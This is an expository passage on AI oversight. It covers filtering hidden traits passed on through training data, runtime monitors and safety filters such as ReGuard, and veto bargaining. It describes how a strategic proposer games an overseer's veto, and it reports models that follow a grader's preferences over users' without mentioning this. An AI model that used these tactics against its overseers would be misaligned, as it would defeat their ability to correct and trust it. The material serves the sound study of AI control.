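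The content of the data doesn't reveal the trait, so a filter might instead estimate how much each example contributes to it. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using three models and three animals for each. They scored the data in two ways, using one set of scores to drop entire number sequences, as a veto does, and the other to make training ignore individual tokens, which is closer to editing.

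To test the scores, they trained one student on the highest-scoring tenth of the data and another on the lowest-scoring tenth. With scores for single tokens, the best of their three estimation methods separated the two students in every case, though by widely varying amounts. With scores for whole sequences, the difference was indistinguishable from zero in three of the nine cases. This is probably because most of the signal comes from a few tokens scattered over many sequences, so averaging over a sequence hides them. But for one model's preference for dogs, removing enough whole sequences reduced the preference more than ignoring individual tokens did. All of these methods require the developer to know which trait to look for.

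*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) compared filtering with rewording. The data were short, ordinary-looking answers from a model with a hidden liking for a person, country or religion. Unlike the number sequences, these answers passed the liking on to models from other companies. No filter in the main comparison caught more than 6 per cent of the answers, not even a language model given a full description of the attack and its target. As an alternative to filtering, the researchers had another model reword every answer.

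They then asked the trained models 50 "name your favourite" questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the target. For models trained on clean data, that percentage was close to zero.

| Trained model | Target | 10% of data removed at random | Fully informed filter | Every answer reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64 | 66 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | Ronald Reagan | 80 | 64 | 60 |
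| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33 | 22 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50 | 56 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Catholicism | 66 | 46 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Ronald Reagan | 78 | 68 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Stalin | 59 | 55 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | United Kingdom | 36 | 32 | 52 |
| Average | | 58 | 51 | 36 |

Rewording left less of the liking than the informed filter in seven of the eight cases, but never removed it completely. Draganov and colleagues call both reductions marginal. With only 50 questions, a difference of a few points in one row means little, but the overall pattern favours rewording. One example of how rewording can help comes from the data with a liking for the United Kingdom. When the rewording model put a list of things people forget to buy for a party into its own words, it replaced the British phrase "Bin liners" with "Trash bags".

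It isn't clear what survived the rewording. The preference spread more strongly through open-ended requests, where the teacher had more freedom over what to write, so some of the signal may lie in the choice of content, which a faithful rewording keeps. The choice of rewriter also matters. In the experiments by Gisler and colleagues, the model with the preference did the paraphrasing, and its rewording introduced the signal.

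Testing the trained model caught more than inspecting the data did. When Draganov and colleagues questioned the models directly, a judge found something odd in all evaluations of affected models and in 30 per cent of those of a clean model. Questioning worked much less well on models that showed the preference only in certain contexts.

Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the student's parameters instead. They train copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and record how the parameters change each time. The skills the student learns vary by dataset, but a hidden trait should push the parameters in roughly the same direction every time. Exaggerating that shared change makes the model bring up the trait even on unrelated topics, so a person can see what it is. Subtracting the change suppresses the trait. On animal preferences in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this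 worked with almost no loss of skill, and nobody had to know the animal in advance. However, the method always finds some shared change, even when there is no hidden trait, so a person still has to judge what the change means.

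## Blocking and correcting a system that acts over time

A sequence of actions can also cause harm when each action is acceptable by itself. Suppose the shop's assistant reads customers' files and emails suppliers as part of its job. An email it sends after reading a file might pass on a customer's details. One strict way for an overseer to prevent this is to approve everything until the assistant reads a file, then veto every email after that.

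Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* uses a rule like this to introduce *security automata*. A security automaton has a set of states. Each state has a list of the actions allowed next and the state each action leads to. The email rule needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the list for "file read" doesn't include sending email. A program called a *monitor* tracks the current state while the system runs. If the system attempts an action that isn't on the current state's list, the monitor halts the system before the action takes effect.

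### What halting can enforce

Schneider proved in 2000 that a monitor that can only halt a system can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. A run (a sequence of actions) that breaks a safety property does so at a definite point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. The email rule is a safety property because nobody can unsend the email.

The proof depends on three constraints on such a monitor. It follows only one run, so it can't enforce a rule about how separate runs compare. For example, if each customer's conversation is a separate run, it can't enforce a rule against offering fewer vouchers to one district. The monitor must also reject a bad run after a finite number of actions. Finally, it can't allow a violation that the system might repair later, because the system might stop first.

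A *liveness property* is a rule that something good eventually happens, such as "every file opened must eventually be closed". However long a file has been open, the program could still close it, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Halting the program wouldn't help, because the file would then never be closed.

Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property, but enforcing the safety property may not achieve the original purpose. A monitor can enforce "never take an eleventh step with a file open" by halting the program after the tenth step, but this leaves the file open. In a similar example from Schneider about online commerce, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except provide the service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

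Schneider also considers a gentler response, notifying the program that its action was unacceptable so that it can try a different one. This is redrawing applied to actions. It lets more programs finish their work, but it doesn't let a monitor enforce more rules, because the program may never propose the action that a rule requires.

### Four kinds of monitor

A monitor that halts every program before its first action enforces every safety property, but it is useless. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) therefore sets two requirements. A monitor is *sound* if everything it lets through obeys the rule. It is *transparent* if it preserves the meaning of every run that already obeys the rule. In the terms used for fallible checkers, a sound monitor has a false approval rate of zero and a transparent one has a true approval rate of 100 per cent.

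They then compare four kinds of monitor:

- A *truncation automaton* can only halt the program.
- A *suppression automaton* can also drop a single action and let the program carry on.
- An *insertion automaton* can halt the program or add actions of its own, but can't drop single actions.
- An *edit automaton* can both drop and add actions.

Truncation is a veto that stops the system at the first rejection, and suppression is a veto on single actions. Insertion and editing count as rewriting because they cause actions the program never proposed to take effect.

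One of their examples concerns a program that acquires a resource, uses it and releases it. Let the resource be a file. Every program in a company opens a file, writes up to two lines and closes it. The disk is filling up, so a new rule allows only one line per file, and the file must still be closed at the end. A program now attempts to open a file, write, write again and close. At the second write, the monitors do the following:

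| Monitor | Actions that take effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | open, write | The file stays open |
| Suppression | open, write, close | The rule holds |
| Insertion | open, write, close (added by the monitor, which then halts the program) | The rule holds |
| Edit | open, write, close | The rule holds |

The truncation automaton could avoid leaving the file open by never letting any program open one, but then it wouldn't be transparent. If the rule instead required at least one line in every file, the suppression automaton would also fail when a program opened and closed a file without writing to it. Only a monitor that can insert actions could add the missing line.

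#### Programs that might stop at any time

The suppression automaton succeeded because every program in the company was sure to close its file. Without that guarantee, "every file opened must be closed" is much harder to enforce. When a program asks to open a file, a truncation or suppression automaton must either allow it, and risk the program stopping before it closes the file, or refuse, and ruin a run that might have been fine. An insertion automaton could close the file immediately as a precaution, but the program could then no longer write to it. (If programs always announce that they are about to exit, the monitor can wait for the announcement and add any missing close.)

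An edit automaton can enforce the rule by waiting. It holds back the request to open the file and everything the program writes, then carries them all out when the program closes the file. If the program stops before then, the disk is unchanged. Databases handle transactions similarly, so that a transfer between two accounts either happens completely or not at all. Ligatti and colleagues prove that an edit automaton using this method can soundly and transparently enforce any rule on runs that end, provided that a computer can check the rule and doing nothing obeys it.

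Weaker monitors can sometimes enforce a policy because an action is unnecessary or harmless to repeat. Suppose users must log in with a password, and an earlier attempt without one makes no difference. A suppression automaton can drop every login without a password, which keeps out anyone who never gives one and doesn't affect users who then log in properly. For insertion, Ligatti and colleagues use the example of San Francisco cable cars, where passengers must show a ticket either before or after boarding. When someone boards without having shown a ticket, the monitor inserts the action of showing it to the driver. It does no harm if the passenger then shows it to the conductor as well.

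If a monitor must pass on each action of a valid run immediately, and programs may do anything, all four kinds of monitor can enforce exactly the safety properties. For example, a monitor that can't wait has to let the program open a file, because the program may be about to use it properly, and the monitor has no chance to act if the program then stops. So rewriting has an advantage over halting only if the monitor can delay actions, something is known about how the program behaves, or the monitor can make changes that make no difference to valid runs.

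Many of an agent's actions can't be postponed while a monitor watches what the agent does next. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker give the example of an email in a later paper, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. A monitor can't tell a program that its email has been sent, check what the program does with the reply, and only then decide whether to send the email. No reply will come unless the email has actually been sent.

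#### Systems that never stop

Some agents run indefinitely, and for these an edit automaton can't enforce every rule. Suppose a program uses two files, A and B, and always opens one before closing the other: open A, open B, close A, open A, close B, open B, and so on forever. It closes every file it opens, so the run is valid. But there is never a moment when both files are closed, so a monitor that waits for such a moment holds back every action forever. With a single file, the monitor can carry out the held actions each time the file closes. (This assumes that the monitor must keep the actions in their original order. If the order across files didn't matter, it could handle each file separately.)

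Edit automata can still enforce some liveness properties on endless runs. For example, they can enforce the rule that a system must eventually carry out an audit if it does anything. The monitor holds back every action until the system performs the audit, but it doesn't make the audit happen. If the system never performs one, none of its actions take effect, which satisfies the rule only because the rule allows a system to do nothing.

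Suppressing actions can likewise satisfy a rule without achieving the rule's purpose. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) describes a server that should answer each request before it accepts another, but sometimes fails to. One of the paper's monitors suppresses any further request until the server answers, so the visible record never contains two requests in a row. A server that stopped answering altogether would also satisfy this rule, but its customers would wait indefinitely.

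### Steps that nobody can block

The theory so far assumes that the monitor can block any action, but some events are beyond its control, such as the passage of time in Schneider's example. A monitor can enforce "nobody waits more than 1,000 program steps" by stopping the program, but it can't enforce "nobody waits more than ten seconds", because time passes even after the program stops.

In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues therefore divide actions into those that a monitor can prevent and those that it can only observe. One of their example rules forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. A monitor can't prevent the failure or the passage of time, but it can enforce the rule by blocking logins. Another rule requires the system to deliver on each request within three time units. If it hasn't delivered by then, the next tick of the clock breaks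 the rule, and the monitor can't block that tick. Both rules are safety properties, but a halting monitor can enforce only the login rule. Whether it can enforce a safety property depends on whether every violation happens through an action that it can prevent.

The monitor could avoid late deliveries by refusing requests. But it would also turn away customers whose deliveries would have arrived on time, so it wouldn't be transparent.

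Control engineers have studied this kind of trade-off since the 1980s, when Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed the theory of *supervisory control*. A supervisor can disable some events, such as starting a machine, but not others, such as the machine breaking down. Their central condition is that, after any sequence of events a rule permits, the rule must also permit every unblockable event that could come next. A supervisor can enforce a rule that meets this condition. Otherwise, it has to enforce a stricter rule by vetoing earlier.

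A designer can find out how much earlier the overseer must block by working backwards from the situations that break the rule. The designer marks those situations as unsafe, then marks every situation from which an unblockable event leads to one already marked, and repeats this second step until it adds nothing new. For example, suppose the shop's assistant creates refund orders. Every hour, an accounting program sends all the orders on file to the bank, which pays them overnight. The shop's checker is meant to prevent payments to the wrong account, but it can block only what the assistant does.

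1. A wrong payment breaks the rule.
2. A wrong order at the bank is unsafe, because the checker can't stop the bank from paying it.
3. A wrong order on file is unsafe, because the checker can't stop the accounting program from sending it to the bank.
4. The situation before the assistant creates the order is safe, because the checker can still block the order.

The checker must therefore verify the account number before the assistant creates the order. This also blocks some wrong orders that the assistant would have corrected within the hour, but it blocks no more than necessary. If the backward search had marked the starting situation as unsafe, no pattern of vetoes could have guaranteed that the rule would hold.

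Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, refine the division further, because being able to block an action doesn't mean being able to perform it:

| | The monitor can add it | The monitor can't add it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor can block it | Opening a file | Decrypting a file |
| The monitor can't block it | A delay before handling a request | A tick of the clock |

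A monitor may be unable to decrypt a file because it doesn't have the key. So even an overseer with permission to rewrite outputs may only be able to block some important actions, not correct them.

### Why refusing is not always safe

Doing nothing is an option for the system in most of these examples, but not for a moving car. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) tested language models as drivers of a simulated car that moves at a constant speed and can't brake. The prompt describes a car with a speed of 10 metres per second and a minimum turning radius of 12 metres. Every half second, or every 5 metres, the model chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight.

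Suppose a round obstacle with a radius of 10 metres lies directly ahead. If the car turns as sharply as it can, it follows a circle whose centre is 12 metres to one side. It misses the obstacle only if the centres of the two circles are at least 12 + 10 = 22 metres apart. By Pythagoras, the car must then begin its turn at least

√(22² − 12²) = 18.4 metres

from the centre of the obstacle, or 8.4 metres from its edge.

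Now suppose the car is 10 metres from the edge and the driver proposes going straight. An overseer that checks only whether the next 5 metres are clear approves. At the next decision, the car is 5 metres from the edge and every option leads to a crash. The overseer's last chance to prevent it was half a second earlier, when it approved going straight. The car is in a dead end, like a text that can no longer end well, except that the drive can't be restarted.

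The *safe set* contains every situation from which some way of acting avoids failure forever. To calculate it, Pandya and colleagues give each situation a value:

V(situation) = the highest, over all ways of acting from then on, of the smallest distance to failure along the way

The safe set is all the situations where V is zero or more. If there is plenty of road on both sides, V is 1.3 metres when the car is 10 metres from the obstacle, because the sharpest turn clears it by that much. At 5 metres V is −2.8, because even the sharpest turn cuts 2.8 metres into the obstacle. V can also be calculated one step at a time:

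V(now) = the highest, over the available actions, of min[distance to failure after the action, V(after the action)]

A *safety filter* uses these values to oversee a driver. If the quantity after "min" is positive for the driver's proposed action, the filter lets the action through. Otherwise it substitutes the action for which that quantity is highest. The filter therefore takes over only when the driver's proposed action would remove the last escape.

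An overseer with only a veto could use the same values to decide what to reject, but it would depend on the driver to propose a safe action in time. Suppose the driver proposes a safe action only once in ten tries, and each try takes a tenth of a second. The car covers 10 metres, on average, before a safe proposal arrives. Starting 10 metres from the obstacle, it has only 1.6 metres to spare. A veto can therefore guarantee safety only if whatever happens after a rejection is safe. Not sending an email is usually safe. A car that could brake would also have a safe fallback, but only while it was far enough from the obstacle to stop.

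Researchers in reinforcement learning use similar filters, called *shields*, to prevent accidents while a system learns by trial and error. Some shields remove dangerous actions before the system chooses, which is a veto in advance. Others check the chosen action and replace it if it is dangerous, which is rewriting. Both need a model of which actions are dangerous, and even a perfect model doesn't help when every available action is dangerous.

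### Testing a guardrail that steers

Pandya and colleagues built a safety filter called ReGuard by training a language model with 1 billion parameters on simulated drives. It reads a text description of the car's position, the obstacles and the edges of the road, and estimates the value of each steering choice. They first let each guardrail do all the driving, to find out how well it could keep the car safe by itself:

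| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter given the exact position as numbers | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Model trained to copy that filter's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Even the filter with exact data failed 13.2 per cent of the time, presumably in part because some drives began outside the safe set. The general-purpose models had no training on this task and are now well behind the best available, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do.

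ReGuard was better at steering than at deciding when to step in. It approved 99 per cent of the actions from which it could still rescue the car, but it overestimated this ability and also approved 44 per cent of those from which it couldn't.

#### Halting compared with steering

The researchers then used the guardrails to oversee three Llama models of different sizes. The guardrails intervened only when they detected danger. For comparison, the researchers built a halt-only guardrail based on LlamaGuard, a widely used filter that classifies text as safe or unsafe. They trained it on 200,000 examples to predict whether the next action would cause a failure, and it stopped the simulation whenever it predicted one.

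The halt-only guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but its success rate was no higher than that of the unguarded models. A drive that the guardrail stops never reaches the goal, so stopping can prevent a crash but can't raise the success rate. The low failure rate is also misleading, because a real car would still be on the road after the guardrail intervened. Pandya and colleagues write that the guardrail gets to "cheat" by shutting off the simulation before the failure occurs.

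ReGuard produced the highest success rate with all three drivers, although the researchers trained it only once, starting from the smallest model. An operator could therefore use the same guardrail with a new driver without access to that driver's parameters.

They also tried having one of the trained steering models take over whenever the halt-only guardrail vetoed an action as dangerous. Success barely improved, even with the model that had reached the goal 81.9 per cent of the time when it did all the driving. The guardrail had learned to recognise actions that would cause a crash immediately, but not actions that would make a later crash unavoidable. By the time it handed over control, even a good steering model often could not avoid crashing. Giving an overseer the power to correct therefore does little if it detects danger too late.

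Part of ReGuard's advantage probably comes from replacing a weak driver with a better one. Pandya and colleagues trained it to reach the goal as well as to avoid obstacles, and the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of better driving from the benefit of escaping danger.

#### Keeping a shopping cart under budget

In the shopping test, a model had to bring an online cart of up to ten items within a $50 budget. It could remove at most five items before the order went through. With k removals left, the safe set consists of the carts that total $50 or less without their k most expensive items.

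Suppose the items cost $30, $25, $20, $15, $12, $10, $10, $8, $8 and $6, for a total of $144. Removing the five most expensive leaves $42, so the cart starts out safe. If the model begins by removing the $6 item, four removals remain and the lowest possible total is $48. If it then removes an $8 item, three removals remain and the lowest possible total is $55. That second removal makes failure certain, but an overseer who checked only that each action lowered the total would have approved it.

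One of the smaller models failed in roughly this way, by removing items and leaving more expensive ones in the cart. ReGuard succeeded on seven of the eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without any special training. The untrained Llama models succeeded on four or five. With eight carts, a difference of one or two could easily be due to chance. The task needs a corrective overseer only because the order goes through at a fixed time. If the overseer could cancel the order, a plain veto would protect the budget, though the user would receive nothing.

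#### An overseer who can only advise

In a third test, the guardrail could only advise a driver, played by another language model, who chose how to steer. This is close to an overseer who rejects with a comment. The driver had no particular instructions in one version, and in the other was told to do the opposite of any advice that didn't sound urgent.

| Driver | Reached the goal without advice | With advice when needed | Steps with advice |
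|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 44.9% | 64.2% | 62.1% |
| Follows only urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 72.4% |

The advice helped both drivers, but the stubborn one still failed on more than half of its drives. The researchers supplied the guardrail with the correct steering choice, so the experiment tested only its ability to persuade, not its judgement. ReGuard learned to stress the danger and put its recommendation in capitals for the driver who wanted urgency.

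### What a simulation leaves out

The simulated track had two obstacles in fixed positions, and the car could only steer. Training the filter that worked from text took 66 hours on a graphics processor, compared with one hour for the filter that received exact positions as numbers. Pandya and colleagues chose driving because it is simple enough that they could calculate a nearly correct answer and compare the guardrails with it. They stress that they aren't proposing that language models should drive cars.

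The method also needs a simulator that reliably detects when something has gone wrong, because ReGuard learned from the consequences of its choices. A driving simulator can crash a car thousands of times, but the shop has no simulator of what happens after its assistant gives a customer bad advice. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many uses of agents have the same problem. ReGuard also learned a single fixed definition of failure, so a new budget or kind of hazard might require more training. As with most deep learning systems, nobody has proved that it will always keep the car safe.

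### How much the overseer has to know

An overseer that vetoes an action has to recognise that it is dangerous, but one that corrects the action also has to know what to do instead. The driving results suggest that this extra knowledge matters a lot. Two of the steering models had the same design but were trained on judgments from different sources. The one trained on a nearly ideal filter's judgments reached the goal 81.9 per cent of the time. The one trained on another language model's judgments reached it 44.4 per cent of the time, and as an overseer it would have replaced some safe actions with dangerous ones. A mistaken veto can also do harm if the fallback is bad, but it can't introduce an action that nobody proposed or planned for.

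People who design corrective monitors face a similar burden. Cassar (2018) points out in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* that most methods require whoever writes a rule to also work out how to enforce it, including exactly where the monitor should drop or insert an action. Aceto and colleagues remove some of this work with a procedure that turns safety properties written in a formal logic into monitors that suppress actions, and they prove that the monitors enforce these properties correctly. Basin and colleagues do something similar for monitors that halt the system. If a finite list of states can express a rule, a program can determine whether a monitor can enforce it, given which actions the monitor can block, and if so can build the monitor. For some richer kinds of rule, such as those that involve arbitrarily deep nesting, they prove that no program can always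 determine whether a monitor can enforce the rule.

A corrective overseer doesn't have to be as capable as the system it oversees. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021) uses edit automata as monitors for the small computers that run pumps and other industrial machines. Malware can infect these computers, as the Stuxnet worm did at an Iranian nuclear site. Each monitor runs on a separate device with no internet or USB connection. It blocks wrong commands, and if the infected controller fails to send the right one, the monitor sends it. The controller still does the complicated work, and the monitor contains only a description of correct behaviour based on the physics of the plant.

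Lanotte and colleagues prove that their monitors are sound and transparent and never bring the controller to a standstill. They tested the monitors on a simulated water-treatment system with five kinds of malware. The design works because an engineer can write down in advance which commands a pump should receive and when. The shop could write similar rules for a few of its assistant's actions, such as closing a customer's file after use. It couldn't write down the right reply to every customer in advance, so for most emails a corrective overseer would have to work out the answer itself.

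## When the proposer adapts to the veto

The results on redrawing assume that drafts are independent draws from a fixed distribution. A stricter overseer changes which drafts are released, but the proposer keeps writing the same mixture. Approved outputs therefore keep their relative proportions, and none becomes more than 1/a times as likely as before, where a is the acceptance rate. Neither result holds if the proposer chooses its drafts with the overseer in mind. It can then always offer the acceptable output that suits it best, even one it would almost never have written without an overseer.

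Suppose an AI agent at the shoe shop proposes how many pairs of boots to order for the winter, and a manager can only approve or reject the proposal. The manager thinks 1,000 pairs is right. The agent's developer trained it to maximise sales volume, so it acts as if the best order were 2,000. If the manager rejects the proposal, the supplier sends its standing order of 600 pairs. If we measure orders in hundreds of pairs above or below the manager's ideal, the fallback is −4, the manager's ideal is 0 and the agent's is 10.

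The manager will accept any order from −4 to 4, because each is at least as close to 0 as the fallback is (we assume the manager approves when indifferent). If the agent drew orders at random, with every order from −10 to 10 equally likely, the first acceptable one would be 2 away from the manager's ideal on average. An agent that plans ahead offers exactly 4, or 1,400 pairs, because that is the acceptable order closest to 10. The manager approves it and ends up no better off than with the fallback.

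### The agenda setter

This model comes from Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. Their *agenda setter* is a public agency that wants the largest possible budget and puts a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal to the voters. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, give the general rule for one overseer. An overseer with ideal p and fallback q accepts everything between q and 2p − q, and the proposer offers the point in that range nearest its own ideal. With the manager's ideal at 0 and the agent's at 10, different fallbacks lead to these results:

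| Fallback | Manager accepts | Outcome | Manager's gain over the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | −12 to 12 | 10 | 2 |
| −4 | −4 to 4 | 4 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | −4 to 4 | 4 | 0 |

The veto is still worth having because without it the agent would order 2,000 pairs. But it usually leaves the manager no better off than the fallback would, so improving the fallback from −4 to −1 brings the order 300 pairs closer to the manager's ideal.

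In Romer and Rosenthal's example, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive a replacement the voters will approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, they approve one so expensive that every voter would have preferred something cheaper. The same logic led Romer and Rosenthal to doubt *zero-base budgeting*, in which an agency must justify its whole budget from nothing. If losing the agency would be a disaster, a fallback of zero helps the agency get more money. A checker that must choose between a poor draft and silence is in a similar position to the voters when the customer urgently needs an answer.

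In this model the overseer never vetoes anything, because the proposer knows what will pass. Cameron and McCarty conclude that one cannot infer anything about the power of vetoes from how often they occur. The manager's log would record an acceptance rate of 100 per cent, and the formula for redrawing would then give a shift of zero nats, even though the threat of a veto cut the order from 2,000 pairs to 1,400.

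Asking for another proposal doesn't help the manager either. If there is a last round, the agent will offer 4 in it, so a manager who rejects 4 earlier lives with the fallback for a while and then gets an offer that is no better. Cameron and McCarty report Primo's 2002 proof that the offers are the same even if the rounds go on forever, as long as each side knows the other's preferences.

### What commitment adds

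Now suppose the manager can adopt a binding rule to approve only 0. The agent must choose between 0, which is 10 away from its ideal, and the fallback, which is 14 away. It offers 0, so the manager gets exactly 1,000 pairs using only the veto.

The rule has to be binding because a manager who receives an offer of 3 would rather approve it than fall back to −4. An agent that expects the manager to give in will make that offer. A program that approves only orders of 1,000 pairs can't make exceptions, which is one advantage of software over a human reviewer, but whoever writes the program has to know that 1,000 is the right number.

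The same rule fails if the standing order is 1,400 pairs, which puts the fallback at 4. The agent then prefers the fallback, which is 6 away from its ideal, to 0, which is 10 away, so it can propose something unacceptable and let the manager reject it. No other rule works, because every order that the manager prefers to 4 is worse than 4 for the agent. The fallbacks −4 and 4 are equally bad for the manager, but a threat to reject works only if rejection is bad for the proposer. A designer choosing between fallbacks that are equally bad for the overseer should therefore pick the one the proposer likes less.

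An overseer can also use commitment to get information out of a proposer. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (Hu and Lei, 2022) describes a policy maker whose adviser knows whether a mild or an aggressive policy suits the circumstances. The two are equally likely. The policy maker gains 1 from a suitable policy, loses 3 from an unsuitable one and gets 0 from doing nothing. Whatever the circumstances, the adviser gets 2 from the aggressive policy, 1 from the mild one and 0 from doing nothing. If every recommendation passed, the adviser would always recommend the aggressive policy, and the policy maker would get −1 on average. Without a commitment, the policy maker does nothing and gets 0.

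Suppose instead that the policy maker commits to approve every mild proposal and to veto aggressive ones half the time. Either proposal is now worth 1 to the adviser, who has no reason to lie. If the adviser proposes the suitable policy each time, the policy maker's average payoff is

½ × 1 + ½ × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = ¾

The drawback is that the policy maker vetoes half of the aggressive proposals despite knowing that they are right. Hu and Lei show that no rule that satisfies the adviser's incentives does better, even if it lets the policy maker replace the proposed policy with any other. The general version of this result assumes that the proposer cares only about what the overseer finally does, that the fallback is worth the same in all circumstances, and that the overseer is more averse to risk than the proposer. When they reversed the last condition, the overseer could get almost everything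 it wanted without any vetoes.

### If the proposer doesn't know what will pass

An overseer that can't commit can still do well if the proposer is unsure of its preferences. Suppose the fallback is −4 and the agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the manager's ideal is −2 and a 40 per cent chance that it is 0, as before. A manager whose ideal is −2 accepts nothing above 0. An offer of 4 would leave the agent 6 away from its own ideal of 10 if it passed and 14 away if it didn't, or 10.8 on average. An offer of 0 passes either way and leaves the agent 10 away. So the agent offers 0, and a manager whose ideal is 0 gets exactly what it wants. If the chance of the stricter manager were only 40 per cent, the agent would gamble on 4 and be vetoed 40 per cent of the time, which wouldn't happen if it knew the manager's ideal.

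*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) studies a proposer that can offer a menu instead of a single option. If the overseer is likely enough to be strict, the proposer does best to offer every option between the fallback and the proposer's own ideal. The overseer then often gets exactly what it wants, even though it can't propose anything. An overseer with a reputation for sharing the proposer's preferences gets a smaller menu, because the proposer sees less risk of a veto.

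When the proposer can make repeated offers, the overseer may reject an acceptable offer to get a better one, and the proposer may learn from each rejection. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) finds that such bargaining can have very different outcomes. In one, the proposer concedes quickly and the overseer gets roughly its ideal unless that ideal is extreme. In another, the proposer does about as well as if it could commit to its offers in advance.

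Their two-type example shows how the proposer can do so well. The fallback is at 0, the proposer's ideal is 10, and the overseer's ideal is either 4 or 7. An overseer at 7 prefers 10 to the fallback. But if the proposer opens with 10 and the overseer rejects it, the proposer will suspect an ideal of 4 and come down to 8, the most that such an overseer accepts. An overseer at 7 prefers 8 to 10, so it rejects 10 and waits. The proposer does better to open just below 4. An overseer at 4 accepts this offer and an overseer at 7 rejects it, so a rejection tells the proposer that the ideal is 7. It then has no reason to come down and can hold out for 10. This beats offering 8 to both types if the probability that the overseer's ideal is 7 is greater than two-thirds.

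Whether the proposer gets information from rejections depends on how the system is built. In strict rejection sampling, it gets none. It does get information if it is an agent that continues from a record of its rejected actions, or if its developer later trains it on the overseer's verdicts.

### If the overseer can't judge the offer

A worse problem arises when the proposer knows more about its offer than the overseer does. In the main example in *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026), each available option has a number x that averages 1. The option is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the overseer, and rejection gives both sides 0. About 86 per cent of options are better than rejection for both sides.

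If the overseer can never evaluate an offer, the proposer offers the option with the highest x. For the distribution in the example, the highest of K values averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is 1.83 for three options and 2.08 for four. Since the overseer loses whenever x is above 2, it should approve everything when the proposer has three options or fewer and reject everything otherwise.

With eight options and a one-in-four chance that the overseer can evaluate the offer, neither blanket policy is stable. If the overseer approved every offer it couldn't evaluate, the proposer would too often pick options that help only itself. If it rejected them all, the proposer would have no reason to pick those options, and approval would become safe. In equilibrium, the overseer approves 17 per cent of the offers it can't evaluate. The proposer makes an offer that is good for both sides 84 per cent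 of the time, but only 34 per cent of all offers pass. These are the average payoffs under three ways of choosing the offer:

| How the offer is chosen | Proposer | Overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer picks freely | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Proposer commits to options good for both, when there are any | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| At random from the eight options | 0.90 | 1.03 |

The bottom row resembles a proposer that draws from a fixed base distribution. The overseer gets ten times as much from this proposer as from one that chooses strategically, and even the proposer would do better if it gave up the choice.

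The trap gets worse as the number of options grows. This is a concern when overseeing a capable AI system that can search through thousands of plans and present one. Improving the overseer's ability to evaluate offers helps both sides at first, because more offers pass. If the overseer can never evaluate offers, requiring the proposer to present a menu of two makes approval worthwhile with up to six available options instead of three. But in the example where the overseer can evaluate a quarter of the time, a menu of two lowers the approval rate from about a third to a quarter once there are eight or more options.

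### If the overseer could amend the proposal

If the manager could edit orders, the agent's offer of 1,400 pairs would be harmless. The manager would change it to 1,000, whatever the fallback was, without committing to anything. So on the simple line, the power to edit is worth 4 more than the veto alone.

The advantage is less clear when the proposer has to find out which order is best. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, ask why the US House of Representatives so often bars itself from amending its committees' bills. A committee that expects amendments has reason to reveal less of what it knows in its proposals. It also has less reason to study the subject, since its expertise will barely affect the result. In their model, the House does better by giving up the power to amend unless its preferences are very far from the committee's or expertise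 is too hard to acquire.

That conclusion depends on whom the overseer consults. *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) shows that when a committee's members have differing interests, the House can get fully efficient results if it can amend proposals, but not if it can only veto them. When the members have similar interests, the veto does better than the power to amend.

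With AI, the effect on effort may matter less, because a developer can instruct an agent to do the research whether or not anyone will edit the result. The effect on candour would remain if training gave the agent different aims from the overseer's.

### Models that aim at the judge's approval

There is some evidence that training can produce such aims. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested whether models follow what they believe to be the preferences of their grader, meaning whatever scores their outputs in training. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a model on invented documents that described the differing preferences of two authorities, such as the grader and the users. They gave the copies the same task and measured how far their behaviour followed the grader's supposed preferences. Versions of OpenAI's o3 from partway through its reinforcement learning,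 without safety training, often followed the grader over users or developers. A model can do this without mentioning the grader, so an overseer who reads its reasoning may not notice.

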